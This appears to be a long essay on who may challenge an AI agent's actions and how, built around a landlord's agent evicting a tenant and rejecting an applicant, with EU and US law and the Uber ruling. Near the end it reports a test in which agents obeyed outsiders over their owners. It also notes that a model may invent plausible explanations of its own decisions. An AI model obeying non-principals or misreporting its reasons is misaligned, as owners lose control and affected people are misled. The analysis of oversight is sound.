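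It is less certain that a right to contest would check the landlord. Huq is sympathetic to worries about concentrated power but thinks that individual rights do little about it. He cites fifty years of experience with the rights of criminal defendants, in which officials have found other ways to get what they want. A landlord who had to review every disputed notice might likewise offer shorter leases. This is a serious limit, and a tenant who fears it has reason to want stronger housing law as well. But the right would still stop the landlord from ignoring the bank statement. If a court can already make the landlord consider the statement promptly and cheaply, the tenant may have most of what this argument demands, but the applicant probably has no such court to go to.

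### Respect

A tenant might trust the agent's accuracy, have little fear of the landlord, and still be angry that nobody would listen. A third argument explains why:

1. People can give reasons and answer for what they do, and a decision that seriously affects them should treat them accordingly.
2. This means telling them the reasons for the decision and considering their answer.
3. An AI agent's unreviewed decision does neither.
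4. Therefore affected people have a claim to reasons and a hearing.

Huq distrusts appeals to dignity, citing a survey which found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses. He also points out that human decision-makers can humiliate people. Welfare claimants may have to describe their failings to a stranger who is in a hurry and might dislike them. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A tenant who really was behind with the rent might well prefer to explain this to software. But somebody who prefers dealing with a machine can still object if their explanation makes no difference. And if human review happens only on request, people who would rather avoid it don't have to face it.

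Huq adds that governments often act without giving reasons, for example when the police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. The state could not function if it had to give reasons every time. This supports limiting the argument to serious decisions, as the first premise does, but it doesn't show that people who lose their homes should go without reasons.

Cary Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, considers what sort of reason is enough by comparing algorithms to thermometers. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but needn't explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could justify its algorithm by describing what it is for and showing that it performs at least as well as the old process. The comparison is helpful, but the food company might accept that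 the thermometer is accurate and still say that the inspector put it in the wrong fridge. The tenant's complaint is similar, so a study of the agent's overall accuracy would not answer it.

Huq also questions whether the law values being heard in person. Most criminal defendants speak through lawyers, so he thinks the right to counsel protects their choice of representative. That may be true, but the lawyer still answers on the defendant's behalf, and the court has to consider that answer.

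The hardest objection to this argument is that software could give reasons and consider replies, as an automated complaints desk would. Huq suspects that wanting a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. Sparks and Jayaram offer a better explanation of the unease. When an official judges us, we can judge them in return by blaming or resenting them, and they are vulnerable to this. We can criticise software, but it makes little sense to blame it. Its designer may be too far from the decision to blame, and may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram compare this situation to dealing with a clerk whose rules leave no discretion, because in both cases people can complain but have nobody to blame.

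Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters. They think a marriage without blame or resentment would lack something essential, but acknowledge that society is not a marriage. Their account does suggest why a tenant politely turned away by such a desk would still want to reach the landlord, someone the tenant can blame.

### Legitimacy

The last argument concerns what gives people reason to go along with decisions they dislike:

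1. People have good reason to accept an authority's decisions against them only if they can get a credible second look.
2. Anyone who exercises authority over people owes them good reason to accept it.
3. Deployers exercise authority over the people their AI agents affect.
4. Therefore deployers owe those people a credible second look.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if the authority lets them speak, seems neutral, treats them with respect and explains itself. The paper's main example is social media. The platforms let far more people publish, but that success did not stop the public from questioning what right a few companies had to make rules about speech.

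This is evidence about what people accept, which can include things they shouldn't. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also reports research in China in which the mere form of legality, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate to the public. A landlord could similarly seem more legitimate to tenants by offering a complaints form, even if every complaint were politely refused. Huq also notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding.

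The reply depends on what "credible" means. According to the paper, reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, the company must not control which cases they may hear, and successful challenges must lead to changes. A tenant who loses before such a reviewer has a reason to accept the result, because the reviewer had a fair chance of finding any mistake. But this reason relies heavily on the accuracy argument, so it too weakens as mistakes become rare.

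The "only if" in the first premise is also too strong. People accept the result of a fair lottery without asking anybody to reconsider it. If the landlord allocated flats by lot, someone who missed out could contest little except whether the draw was fair. The premise is more plausible for decisions that depend on facts about a person, as the decisions about the tenant and the applicant do.

A landlord with sixty flats also probably has little authority over an applicant, who can look elsewhere. A screening service that most landlords in the city use has more, because its report follows the applicant from one landlord to the next, much as a platform's rules apply to everyone who wants an audience. The legitimacy argument therefore supports a claim against the screening service better than a claim against a small landlord.

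### If machines decide better than people

Huq ends by proposing a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system would at least have to meet industry standards and avoid flawed training data, and he leaves it to further work to spell out what privacy, equality and due process require. Coglianese endorses insisting on better decisions, whoever makes them, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He thinks people may one day demand machine decisions as a right. He writes that eBay's automated system for settling disputes works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Three years earlier, he had put more weight on human contact and wanted automated governments to keep giving people chances to speak to a person and have their troubles acknowledged.

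A well-calibrated agent would benefit the tenant, but it would satisfy Huq's right even if it were wrong about 2% of tenants, including this one. Huq accepts this, and says that the question for Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. If the system was flawed, she would need to be able to show this to somebody who had to respond. So a right to a better decision seems to require some form of contestation, at least if individuals are to use it.

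More accurate AI systems would weaken the accuracy argument most, and the legitimacy argument to the extent that it relies on catching mistakes. They would barely affect the non-domination argument, because Pettit's objection to the indulgent employer does not depend on the employer making mistakes. The respect argument would also hold, although people may feel its force less often if they rarely have anything to complain about.

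None of this shows that the reviewer has to be human. For accuracy, the best reviewer is the one that catches the most errors for the money. If software could check disputed payments for one euro each and still catch 40% of errors, review would save more than it costs at any error rate above 0.125%. Cheap automated review might therefore preserve the accuracy argument even as agents make fewer errors. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that non-domination may also favour automating appeals, because a human reviewer's discretion could become a source of domination. The tenant would need some assurance that the landlord couldn't rig the software or switch it off.

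The respect argument comes closest to requiring a human. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, argues that some machine decisions would be unjust even if human experts agreed with them, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for decisions about life or liberty. This is plausible for a prison sentence, less clear for an eviction, and hard to believe for a rejected flat application. It also doesn't follow that the human must explain the decision better than the machine could. Cox (2026) questions arguments for human decision-makers that rest on explanation, because human judges are sometimes uncertain what they ought to do. In most cases the respect argument requires only that a person be accountable for the result.

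### Contesting a far more capable decision-maker

All of these arguments depend on affected people being able to usefully challenge a decision. That is easy when the agent has misread a bank transfer. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a hypothetical superintelligent system with legal authority over a limited area, and argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Pettit's theory, for example, relies on people being able to tell when interference is arbitrary. Rost concludes that Pettit's theory can't simply be extended to a system far more capable than the people contesting its decisions, and that new theory is needed.

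Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing, was opaque because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret. The model was simple, and people could have understood it if they had seen it. A system is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow its reasoning even with full access.

People can sometimes judge a system they don't understand by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can check this from its track record. Legislators don't need to understand a central bank's models to notice that inflation is above target. But Rost points out that a very capable system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also influence the measures people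 use to judge it. The landlord's agent already raises the first problem on a small scale, because it rejects applicants it predicts will fall behind on rent, so nobody finds out whether they would have paid.

A central bank can be hard to understand, but its leaders still have to testify to legislators, who can replace them. Rost argues that these checks would weaken together with a vastly more capable AI system, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the system's performance for themselves.

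These are strong reasons not to rely on the public to supervise such a system as a whole. But a person challenging a single decision may not need to understand the system, just as a patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still say which knee hurts. However sophisticated the agent is, the tenant can show that the rent was paid, and the applicant can show that the screening report describes someone else. They need a reviewer who will check these facts, and the reviewer doesn't need to understand how the agent reasons either.

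Predictions are much harder to dispute. If a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of falling into arrears, the applicant has no document that proves otherwise. Another AI system might examine the prediction for the applicant, and Huq mentions software that already explains other models' outputs. But the applicant would then have to trust the second system instead. Rost suggests restricting superintelligent systems to areas where people can assess the results, but this would help only if somebody recorded them.

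People can dispute a decision even when the prediction behind it is perfect. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that people who know more are therefore entitled to rule. Whether a 10% risk of arrears justifies refusing somebody a home depends partly on how landlords and tenants should share risk. The applicant can raise that question with the landlord without understanding the model.

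## Standing: who may call an AI agent's action into question

The rejected applicant could point out that the screening report describes someone else, and the landlord could reply that he answers only to his tenants. Whether the landlord may dismiss the challenge on that ground is a question of standing. A person has standing if others must recognise them as someone who may bring a challenge. The challenge need not turn out to be right, just as a claim in Feinberg's sense need not be valid.

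Three questions about standing are easy to confuse: whom the action affects, whom it affects enough to give them a challenge of their own, and who may bring a challenge for somebody else. A landlord could consistently accept that an eviction affects a tenant's children and still hear only the person who signed the lease, but he would be setting a very high threshold for how much an action must affect people before they can challenge it themselves.

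### The all-affected principle

Democratic theorists have argued for decades about the similar question of who should have a say in a collective decision. One answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately began listing its odd results. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because the winner would make such a difference to them.

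The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted results of this kind. In an influential 2007 article, he argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. He included possible effects because nobody can know whom a decision will affect until they know the options and which one wins. His principle would give anyone who might ever want to live in the city a vote on the landlord's letting policy.

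The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people whom a law binds. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this principle also reaches well beyond borders, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism or counterfeiting their currency. It would still be too narrow for oversight, though. The notice obliges the tenant to leave, but the rejection doesn't oblige the applicant to do anything, so the applicant would have no say.

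Goodin thinks that proximity once mattered because neighbours were likely to have frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings, and that people should now look for those features directly. The tenant's dealings with the landlord have all four, while the applicant's consist of one form and one email. But Goodin notes that a single meeting with an oncologist can matter more than years of chatting with the people next door. Depth is therefore the best guide to who may challenge a single action, and the applicant's dealings were deep enough that they lost a home as a result.

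Goodin was writing about votes, and a challenge is a smaller demand. It usually comes after the action, when the effects have begun to show, so there is less need to include everyone who might have suffered. It also gives the challenger an answer rather than a share in the decision. It sounds absurd for Dahl's friend to vote for president, but not to ask an American consulate to reconsider a visa. Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds of influence than a vote, including a right to speak at a council meeting and a duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire". If someone's important interests suffer and they have no influence, that is a reason to investigate. Used this way, the principle would give the landlord a reason to consider the applicant, but would not settle what he owes them.

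Even so, an eviction affects the tenant's employer, the children's school and the corner shop. Somebody has to draw a line.

### Harm, rights or being the target

Suppose the applicant was refused the flat because of a report about a debtor with the same name. The screening service attaches the debt to anyone of that name, so it will harm other people's applications later. Suppose also that the tenant has a neighbour who can't drive and relies on the tenant for lifts to hospital three times a week. Whether these other people have standing could depend on how badly the action harms them, whether it affects one of their rights, or whether it was aimed at them.

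| | Serious harm | A right at stake | Target of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Yes | Yes, under the tenancy | Yes |
| Rejected applicant | Often | Disputed | Yes |
| Neighbour | Yes, without another way to get to hospital | No | No |
| Later applicants | Yes, once they apply | Disputed | Not yet |

A threshold of harm reflects what people care about, and European data protection law uses a similar threshold for automated decisions, covering those with legal or similarly significant effects. But it requires the landlord to find out a lot about people's lives, and an applicant with three other offers might fail the test even though the report about them was just as wrong. The harm also has to be judged as if the challenger is right. Otherwise the applicant would have to prove the report wrong before anyone agreed to hear the challenge.

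If only people whose rights are at stake have standing, the neighbour is excluded, because the landlord doesn't owe them a lift. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, by the political theorist Mark Warren, proposes a broader test in the same spirit, based on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Having a home would surely count as such an interest. A test based on rights is weaker because people disagree about which rights applicants have. Nobody has a right to this particular flat, but the applicant may well have a right not to be turned down because of a stranger's debts. Under a rights test, a landlord who denies that this right exists can also refuse to hear the argument for it.

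Being the target is the easiest test to apply, because the target's name is on the notice. North Carolina already uses this test for one kind of AI harm. Its law on private images, which has covered realistic AI-made images since 2024, lets the person depicted sue for damages and have the image destroyed. A pending bill on deepfakes would instead let "any person aggrieved by a violation" sue, which is closer to a test of harm. But the target test leaves out the tenant's children, because the agent addressed its notice only to the tenant.

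A sensible rule would give standing to the targets of an action, without requiring them to prove harm, and to anyone who would lose the same thing the action takes from the target. The children qualify because they would lose the same home. The neighbour doesn't qualify, because the neighbour would lose only the tenant's kindness and would have had no complaint against anyone if the tenant had chosen to move. This is hard on the neighbour, who can tell the landlord about the mistake but can't require an answer. Later applicants gain standing when a landlord uses the record against them, but until then they don't know that it will affect them.

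A person either has standing or doesn't, but some challenges can receive more attention than others. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether a person's vote should count for more the more a decision affects them. The idea suits reviews fairly well. A person might spend an afternoon reviewing an eviction, while an unanswered enquiry might get an automated check. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. That would work badly for challenges. If each tenant were allowed ten, a tenant whose payment the agent misread every month would run out in the tenth month and still be getting notices.

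### When nobody took a decision

These tests are easiest to apply to a scoring system, which produces one score about one person for a purpose chosen in advance. They are harder to apply to an agent, which may harm people through steps that nobody thought of as decisions.

Suppose two hundred people enquire about the empty flat. The agent answers the forty whose messages look most promising, and the flat is let before the agent reaches the others. The landlord could truthfully say that the agent had only sorted an inbox and that nobody had rejected the other hundred and sixty.

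Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's email affects the recipient, its post affects the audience, and its change to an account through another company's system affects the account holder. These people may not know that an AI system was involved. Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that the AI Act's duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI should extend to everyone whose rights or interests the agent affects. This is a broad reading of the duty, since an account holder whose record the agent changes hasn't interacted with it.

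The chain gets longer when one agent delegates to another. The landlord's agent might pass the advertising to a specialised agent, which shows the flat mainly to people under forty. Older people who never see the advertisement have lost a chance at the flat. But an assessment of the landlord's agent could easily miss them, because that agent's stated purpose doesn't mention choosing an audience. Under ISO/IEC 42005, an international guidance standard on AI impact assessment, organisations should identify the people an AI system affects directly and indirectly. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standard has no method for cases where each sub-agent adds its own set of affected people.

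Agents may also find new tools while they work. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system should have written agreements with its suppliers, but it cannot have one with a service that the agent has only just discovered. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the operators of these tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, but still advise providers to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions and the people whose rights it can affect.

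That is good advice, but their own arithmetic shows why the inventory will have gaps:

possible paths = (number of tools)^(number of steps)

An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of six steps could follow up to a million different paths, so nobody can list in advance everyone it might affect. If the landlord hears complaints only from the kinds of people listed beforehand, he will turn away those whom nobody foresaw. Standing should therefore depend on what the agent did to someone, whether or not anyone expected it or called it a decision. The hundred and sixty people whose messages were in the inbox could then ask how the agent sorted them.

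Developers and researchers seem to have given little thought to who may challenge an AI agent's action. Of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and obtain a review, and it was a general work on designing contestable AI systems, not an account of a working agent. A single researcher did most of the coding of these documents. Companies may also have procedures that they don't publish, but those are of little use to an outsider who wants to complain.

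### A benefits claimant in North Carolina

People can have legal standing but be unable to use it because they don't know an AI system was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* examines this problem in North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and 49 AI policy documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina.

The state's rules on responsible use require an agency to notify people whom its AI systems may affect, but the rules also say that they create no right enforceable against the state. In Hohfeld's terms, the agency's duty gives the claimant no claim. A state plan published in July 2026 recommends, by March 2027, telling people when AI plays a part in deciding their eligibility for benefits, and says that AI will not make the final determination. Both are only recommendations, and neither gives the claimant a new way to complain.

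As of September 2026, the researchers had found no legal instrument in force that gave a benefits claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, challenge its role, or have its error corrected. They did not search every state law, and they name two recent measures that might change this finding.

The claimant can already use North Carolina's general appeal for public assistance, which goes to a county hearing, then a state hearing, and then the courts. The claimant can also inspect the case file. Someone whose income the system recorded wrongly could win that appeal without mentioning AI, so a defender of the present arrangement could reasonably ask what an AI-specific right would add.

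Knowing that software was involved would help a claimant most when the error isn't visible in one person's file. If software has misread the same kind of payslip for three hundred claimants, each of them sees only a wrong figure and probably blames a clerk. A claimant who knew about the software could ask whether it had made the same mistake elsewhere. So standing to appeal the outcome is valuable, but the claimant also needs to know enough to identify the cause.

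A right to notice should also be hard to remove. In 2024 the federal government told its agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and to let them opt out. The policy that replaced this one in April 2025 kept the requirements for appeals and human oversight but dropped those for notice and opting out. Colorado has put rights to notice, correction and human review into a statute that takes effect in January 2027, but people there can't sue under it and must rely on the attorney general to enforce it.

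### Speaking for people who cannot be found

Some harms are spread across so many people that no one person has much of a complaint. Suppose a faulty screening model marks down 10,000 applicants, cutting each one's chance of getting a flat from 30% to 28%. About 200 of them lose a flat they would otherwise have got, but nobody can tell which 200. A loss of two percentage points would fall below most thresholds of harm, so all 10,000 might be denied standing if their complaints were judged separately.

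*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes. In these disputes, an identifiable person who was plainly harmed by an AI system usually brought the challenge, while public-interest groups more often acted for everyone exposed to a harm that was diffuse or hard to trace. Four disputes, including one over UK exam grades set by an algorithm in 2020, ended within a year. In all four, the harm was immediate and traceable to a particular institution, and a cheap alternative was available.

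A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, has gone more slowly. The plaintiffs say its software discriminated by race, age and disability across thousands of applications to many employers. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that employers made the decisions. The court rejected that argument, but the case was still unresolved when Pi and colleagues wrote. They chose disputes that had left a public record, so these cases can't show how often challenges succeed, but they show why harm is hard to contest when it is scattered.

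Individual challenges can also leave the cause in place. In Arkansas, an algorithm set home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and nearly half of them had their hours cut substantially. Officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system. The screening service could similarly delete the debt from one applicant's file and leave it on everyone else's, so later applicants need somebody to challenge the record itself.

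An association could do this, much as organisations have complained on behalf of Uber drivers. However, a group representing the landlord's existing tenants might favour strict screening, since its members would live next to whoever got the flat. An association should therefore have to show whom it represents and that it shares their interest in the outcome. It should be able to challenge a record or a practice for everyone, but not settle anyone's individual claim without their consent. If it loses, a later applicant should still be able to prove that the debt belongs to someone else.

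Some diffuse harms have no association to represent the people affected, and some have no obvious wrongdoer. Members of the North Carolina council worried most about people without access to the technology, such as rural residents who can't afford an internet connection. *Between Niti and Nyaya* recommends designating a public agency to answer for harms like these. This would be better than nothing, but people would still depend on the agency's willingness to act.

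The technical standards behind AI agents also affect many people who have no say in them. *Agentic AI* (2026) examines the governance of the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Organisations representing users or the public have no formal standing in that governance, and people affected by a change to the standard have no procedure for contesting it. The paper suggests a duty to users like the one American investment advisers owe their clients. Such a duty would help the landlord, who uses the agent, more than the tenant.

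### Would agents still get anything done?

If everyone an agent affects can challenge it, the landlord might reasonably fear that the agent will never finish a task. Two hundred people apply for the flat and 199 don't get it. At 30 euros a review, hearing a complaint from each of them would cost 5,970 euros, which could be several months' rent. Some applicants will also have agents of their own, which can write complaints continuously.

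The cost would be much lower if a challenger had to name something specific, such as a fact the agent got wrong or a reason it should not have used. Most of the 199 lost to someone else and have no such error to name. If ten do, the reviews cost 300 euros. This requirement is fair only if the rejection includes the reasons, because otherwise it will stop the applicants who know least. The landlord could also combine challenges to the same record and check it once. Some cost will still remain, and a small landlord may decide that it is simpler to let the flat to the first applicant who can pay the rent. It isn't obvious that this would leave the other applicants worse off.

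A challenge doesn't have to stop the agent, and who may order a pause is a separate question from who may complain. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval make people careless, and would reserve human attention for steps that are serious, uncertain, hard to undo or likely to affect outsiders. Nannini and colleagues propose software that works out which of an agent's planned actions depend on a disputed one and suspends only those. If the tenant disputes the notice, the agent should hold back its report to the screening service, which relies on the same two missing payments, and any advertisement for the tenant's flat. It could carry on answering enquiries about other flats. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that such software isn't yet on the market, so for now a landlord would have to suspend the related actions by hand.

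A more serious danger is that outsiders might gain control of the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite a test of working agents with access to email and other systems, in which some agents obeyed people other than their owners and let them take partial control. If the landlord's agent withdrew a notice whenever somebody objected, tenants who really were in arrears would soon learn to object, and so would fraudsters. The tenant's challenge should therefore go to the landlord, who must consider it and can then instruct the agent.

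## Contestation: what a challenge involves and what the law grants

Once the landlord accepts that the tenant and the applicant may challenge what the agent did, he has to decide how thoroughly to consider their challenges. He could glance at the rent account for ten seconds or hold a full hearing, and say in either case that he had considered them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that American law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, and tried to work out how it would operate in practice. US proposals for regulating AI mostly aimed to check whole systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban wanted to add a right modelled on due process, the constitutional tradition behind Eldridge's case.

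### From the letter to the answer

A complete challenge has six steps, and a failure at any of them can defeat a good case. The affected person learns what happened, gets the reasons for it, sees the evidence and gives their side. An independent reviewer who can change the result then considers the case, and the person receives a reasoned answer by a deadline.

The applicant was sent no notice, but a letter like the tenant's can also be inadequate. A useful notice would explain what happened, whether software did it, who is responsible and how to object. People often don't know that they can object. In a survey published in April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

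A landlord's reason for rejecting an applicant can be true but too vague to dispute, such as "you did not meet our criteria". If the landlord instead says "you owe a previous landlord 4,000 pounds", the applicant can reply that the debt is someone else's. When an AI agent rejected the applicant and the landlord asks it why, the language model may write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. The agent's log is a better source because it shows which records the agent opened and which of the landlord's limits it applied.

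The tenant already holds the bank statement, but the applicant needs evidence that the landlord and the screening service hold. Companies often refuse such requests by claiming a trade secret. For this reason, teachers in Houston at first couldn't examine the model that rated them, as Pi and colleagues recount. Most challengers don't need the formula, though, and the applicant may only need to see the debtor's date of birth. The EU's Court of Justice decided a harder case in 2025, in which a phone company had rejected a customer because of an automated credit check. It ruled that when a company claims a trade secret, the regulator or a court must see the disputed information and decide how much the customer may have. Because evidence can also disappear, the landlord should save the agent's log and copies of any web pages it relied on as soon as a challenge arrives.

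A hearing doesn't have to be in person, and a tenant who needs to show a bank statement can do so by letter. But an online form with five reasons to tick may have no box for a payment that the agent matched to the wrong flat. Timing matters too, because a hearing in the third month is too late for a tenant whose notice gives two months to leave.

The manager who approved the notice shouldn't review it, and a reviewer who agrees with the tenant needs the power to withdraw it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance says reviewers should have real authority to overrule an algorithm and should use that authority when warranted. Kenya's data regulator adopted a similar requirement in 2026. Reviewers with this authority may still miss mistakes.

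The answer has to address what the challenger said. If they sent a bank statement, "We have looked at your case again and our decision stands" is not enough. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. A month is just about quick enough for a tenant with two months' notice, but too slow for a rental applicant if somebody else moves into the flat within days. The challenge can then only protect the applicant's next application.

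How much of this should a law spell out? Kaminski and Urban sort the possibilities along two axes. One runs from precise rules to open standards, and the other from procedure to substantive rights. Applied to the landlord, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Procedure | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | He must answer within fourteen days | He must withdraw the notice if bank records show that the tenant paid |
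| Standard | He must give the tenant a fair chance to respond | He must not act on unreliable records |

A tenant without a lawyer can use a rule such as a fourteen-day deadline for a reply, because anyone can count the days. But a landlord can meet that deadline with a form letter. A standard is harder to evade like this, but it is also harder to enforce, since the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Rules seem better suited to notice, access and deadlines, where the landlord gains from vagueness, while standards seem better suited to the review itself, where nobody can foresee every kind of mistake.

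### Building oversight in, and giving people something to invoke

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. A provider that breaches Article 14 answers to a public authority. An applicant harmed by the system can't demand that the provider comply or that an overseer look at their case.

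This makes oversight a property of the system, and it may prevent a lot of harm. But Pi and Proctor, in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that preventive rules need to be accompanied by redress for harms that happen anyway. Affected people can invoke some other provisions. The AI Act dates in the table are for systems listed in Annex III.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What an affected person gets | Applies from |
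|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Nothing to invoke | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer | Notice that a high-risk system is making a decision about them or helping to make it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Public authority | A chance to complain about a breach of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
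| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation that controls the data | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest | 25 May 2018 |

Anyone who thinks somebody has breached the AI Act can complain to the supervising authority under Article 85, without showing that they suffered serious harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to decide the complainant's own case.

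Article 86 is closer to an entitlement, because it lets a person demand an explanation that the deployer must provide. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording is generous because the person doesn't have to prove the harm before asking. But the deployer owes only an explanation and can refuse to reconsider the decision.

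The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices start later still, in August 2028. Articles 85 and 86 aren't among the exceptions in the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, so they seem to have applied since August 2026.

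For sixteen months, people can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role, but the AI Act doesn't yet require deployers to tell them that such a system was involved. A deployer might also argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027, because the classification rules don't apply until then. That argument might not succeed, since Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

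Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A screening service that released its model in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to avoid redesigning it, although a company that keeps improving its product could lose this exemption fairly soon.

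### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR goes further than the AI Act's articles because it lets people challenge a decision. It generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't set out a procedure for these safeguards, and in Kaminski and Urban's scheme it is closer to a standard than a rule.

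Its obvious weakness is the word "solely". If the landlord's agent drafts a rejection and the manager approves it without reading it, the landlord can claim that a human decided. Two companies can also divide a decision so that neither seems responsible for it.

The Court of Justice addressed that second problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The person asked SCHUFA for information about the score and asked it to delete data they believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its scoring in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

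The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it. Under this ruling, if the landlord's agent turns down anyone with a low score from the screening service, the rejected applicant may have a claim against the service as well as the landlord. It is less clear whether the ruling applies if the service sends only a list of debts, because the Court was considering a prediction about whether someone would pay.

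In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land.

These rights may soon become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. At present, if a human could have made the decision equally well, that can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary. Under the proposal, it would no longer be enough by itself to defeat that claim. A company could also resist a request for personal data by arguing that the person wanted it for a purpose other than data protection, such as an employment dispute.

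*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied these proposals to four earlier disputes. The study concluded that workers would have to make more specific requests and challenge more refusals just to obtain records their employer already held. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. Some of that saving may be real, but workers who can't see the records have little evidence to bring to a hearing, even if they keep the right to one.

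None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### What 171 Uber drivers obtained

The largest case so far under Article 22 began with drivers in France who lost access to the Uber app. Drivers in the union FO-INV, helped by the Swiss association PersonalData.IO, established that Uber had disconnected some of them temporarily or permanently. Clavey (2026) reports in *Uber : 825 millions d'euros d'amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs* that their complaint described identical automatic messages based on a single template. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, took the case to the French data protection authority, the CNIL,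 on behalf of 171 drivers. The CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and an addition to it in 2021, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026).

Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. It had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority found that it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority concluded that no human took part in any of these decisions and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the process.

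The same French complaint had already led to a fine of 10 million euros in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and one of 290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber another 824,990,000 euros. PPC Land calculates that this was about 1.85% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

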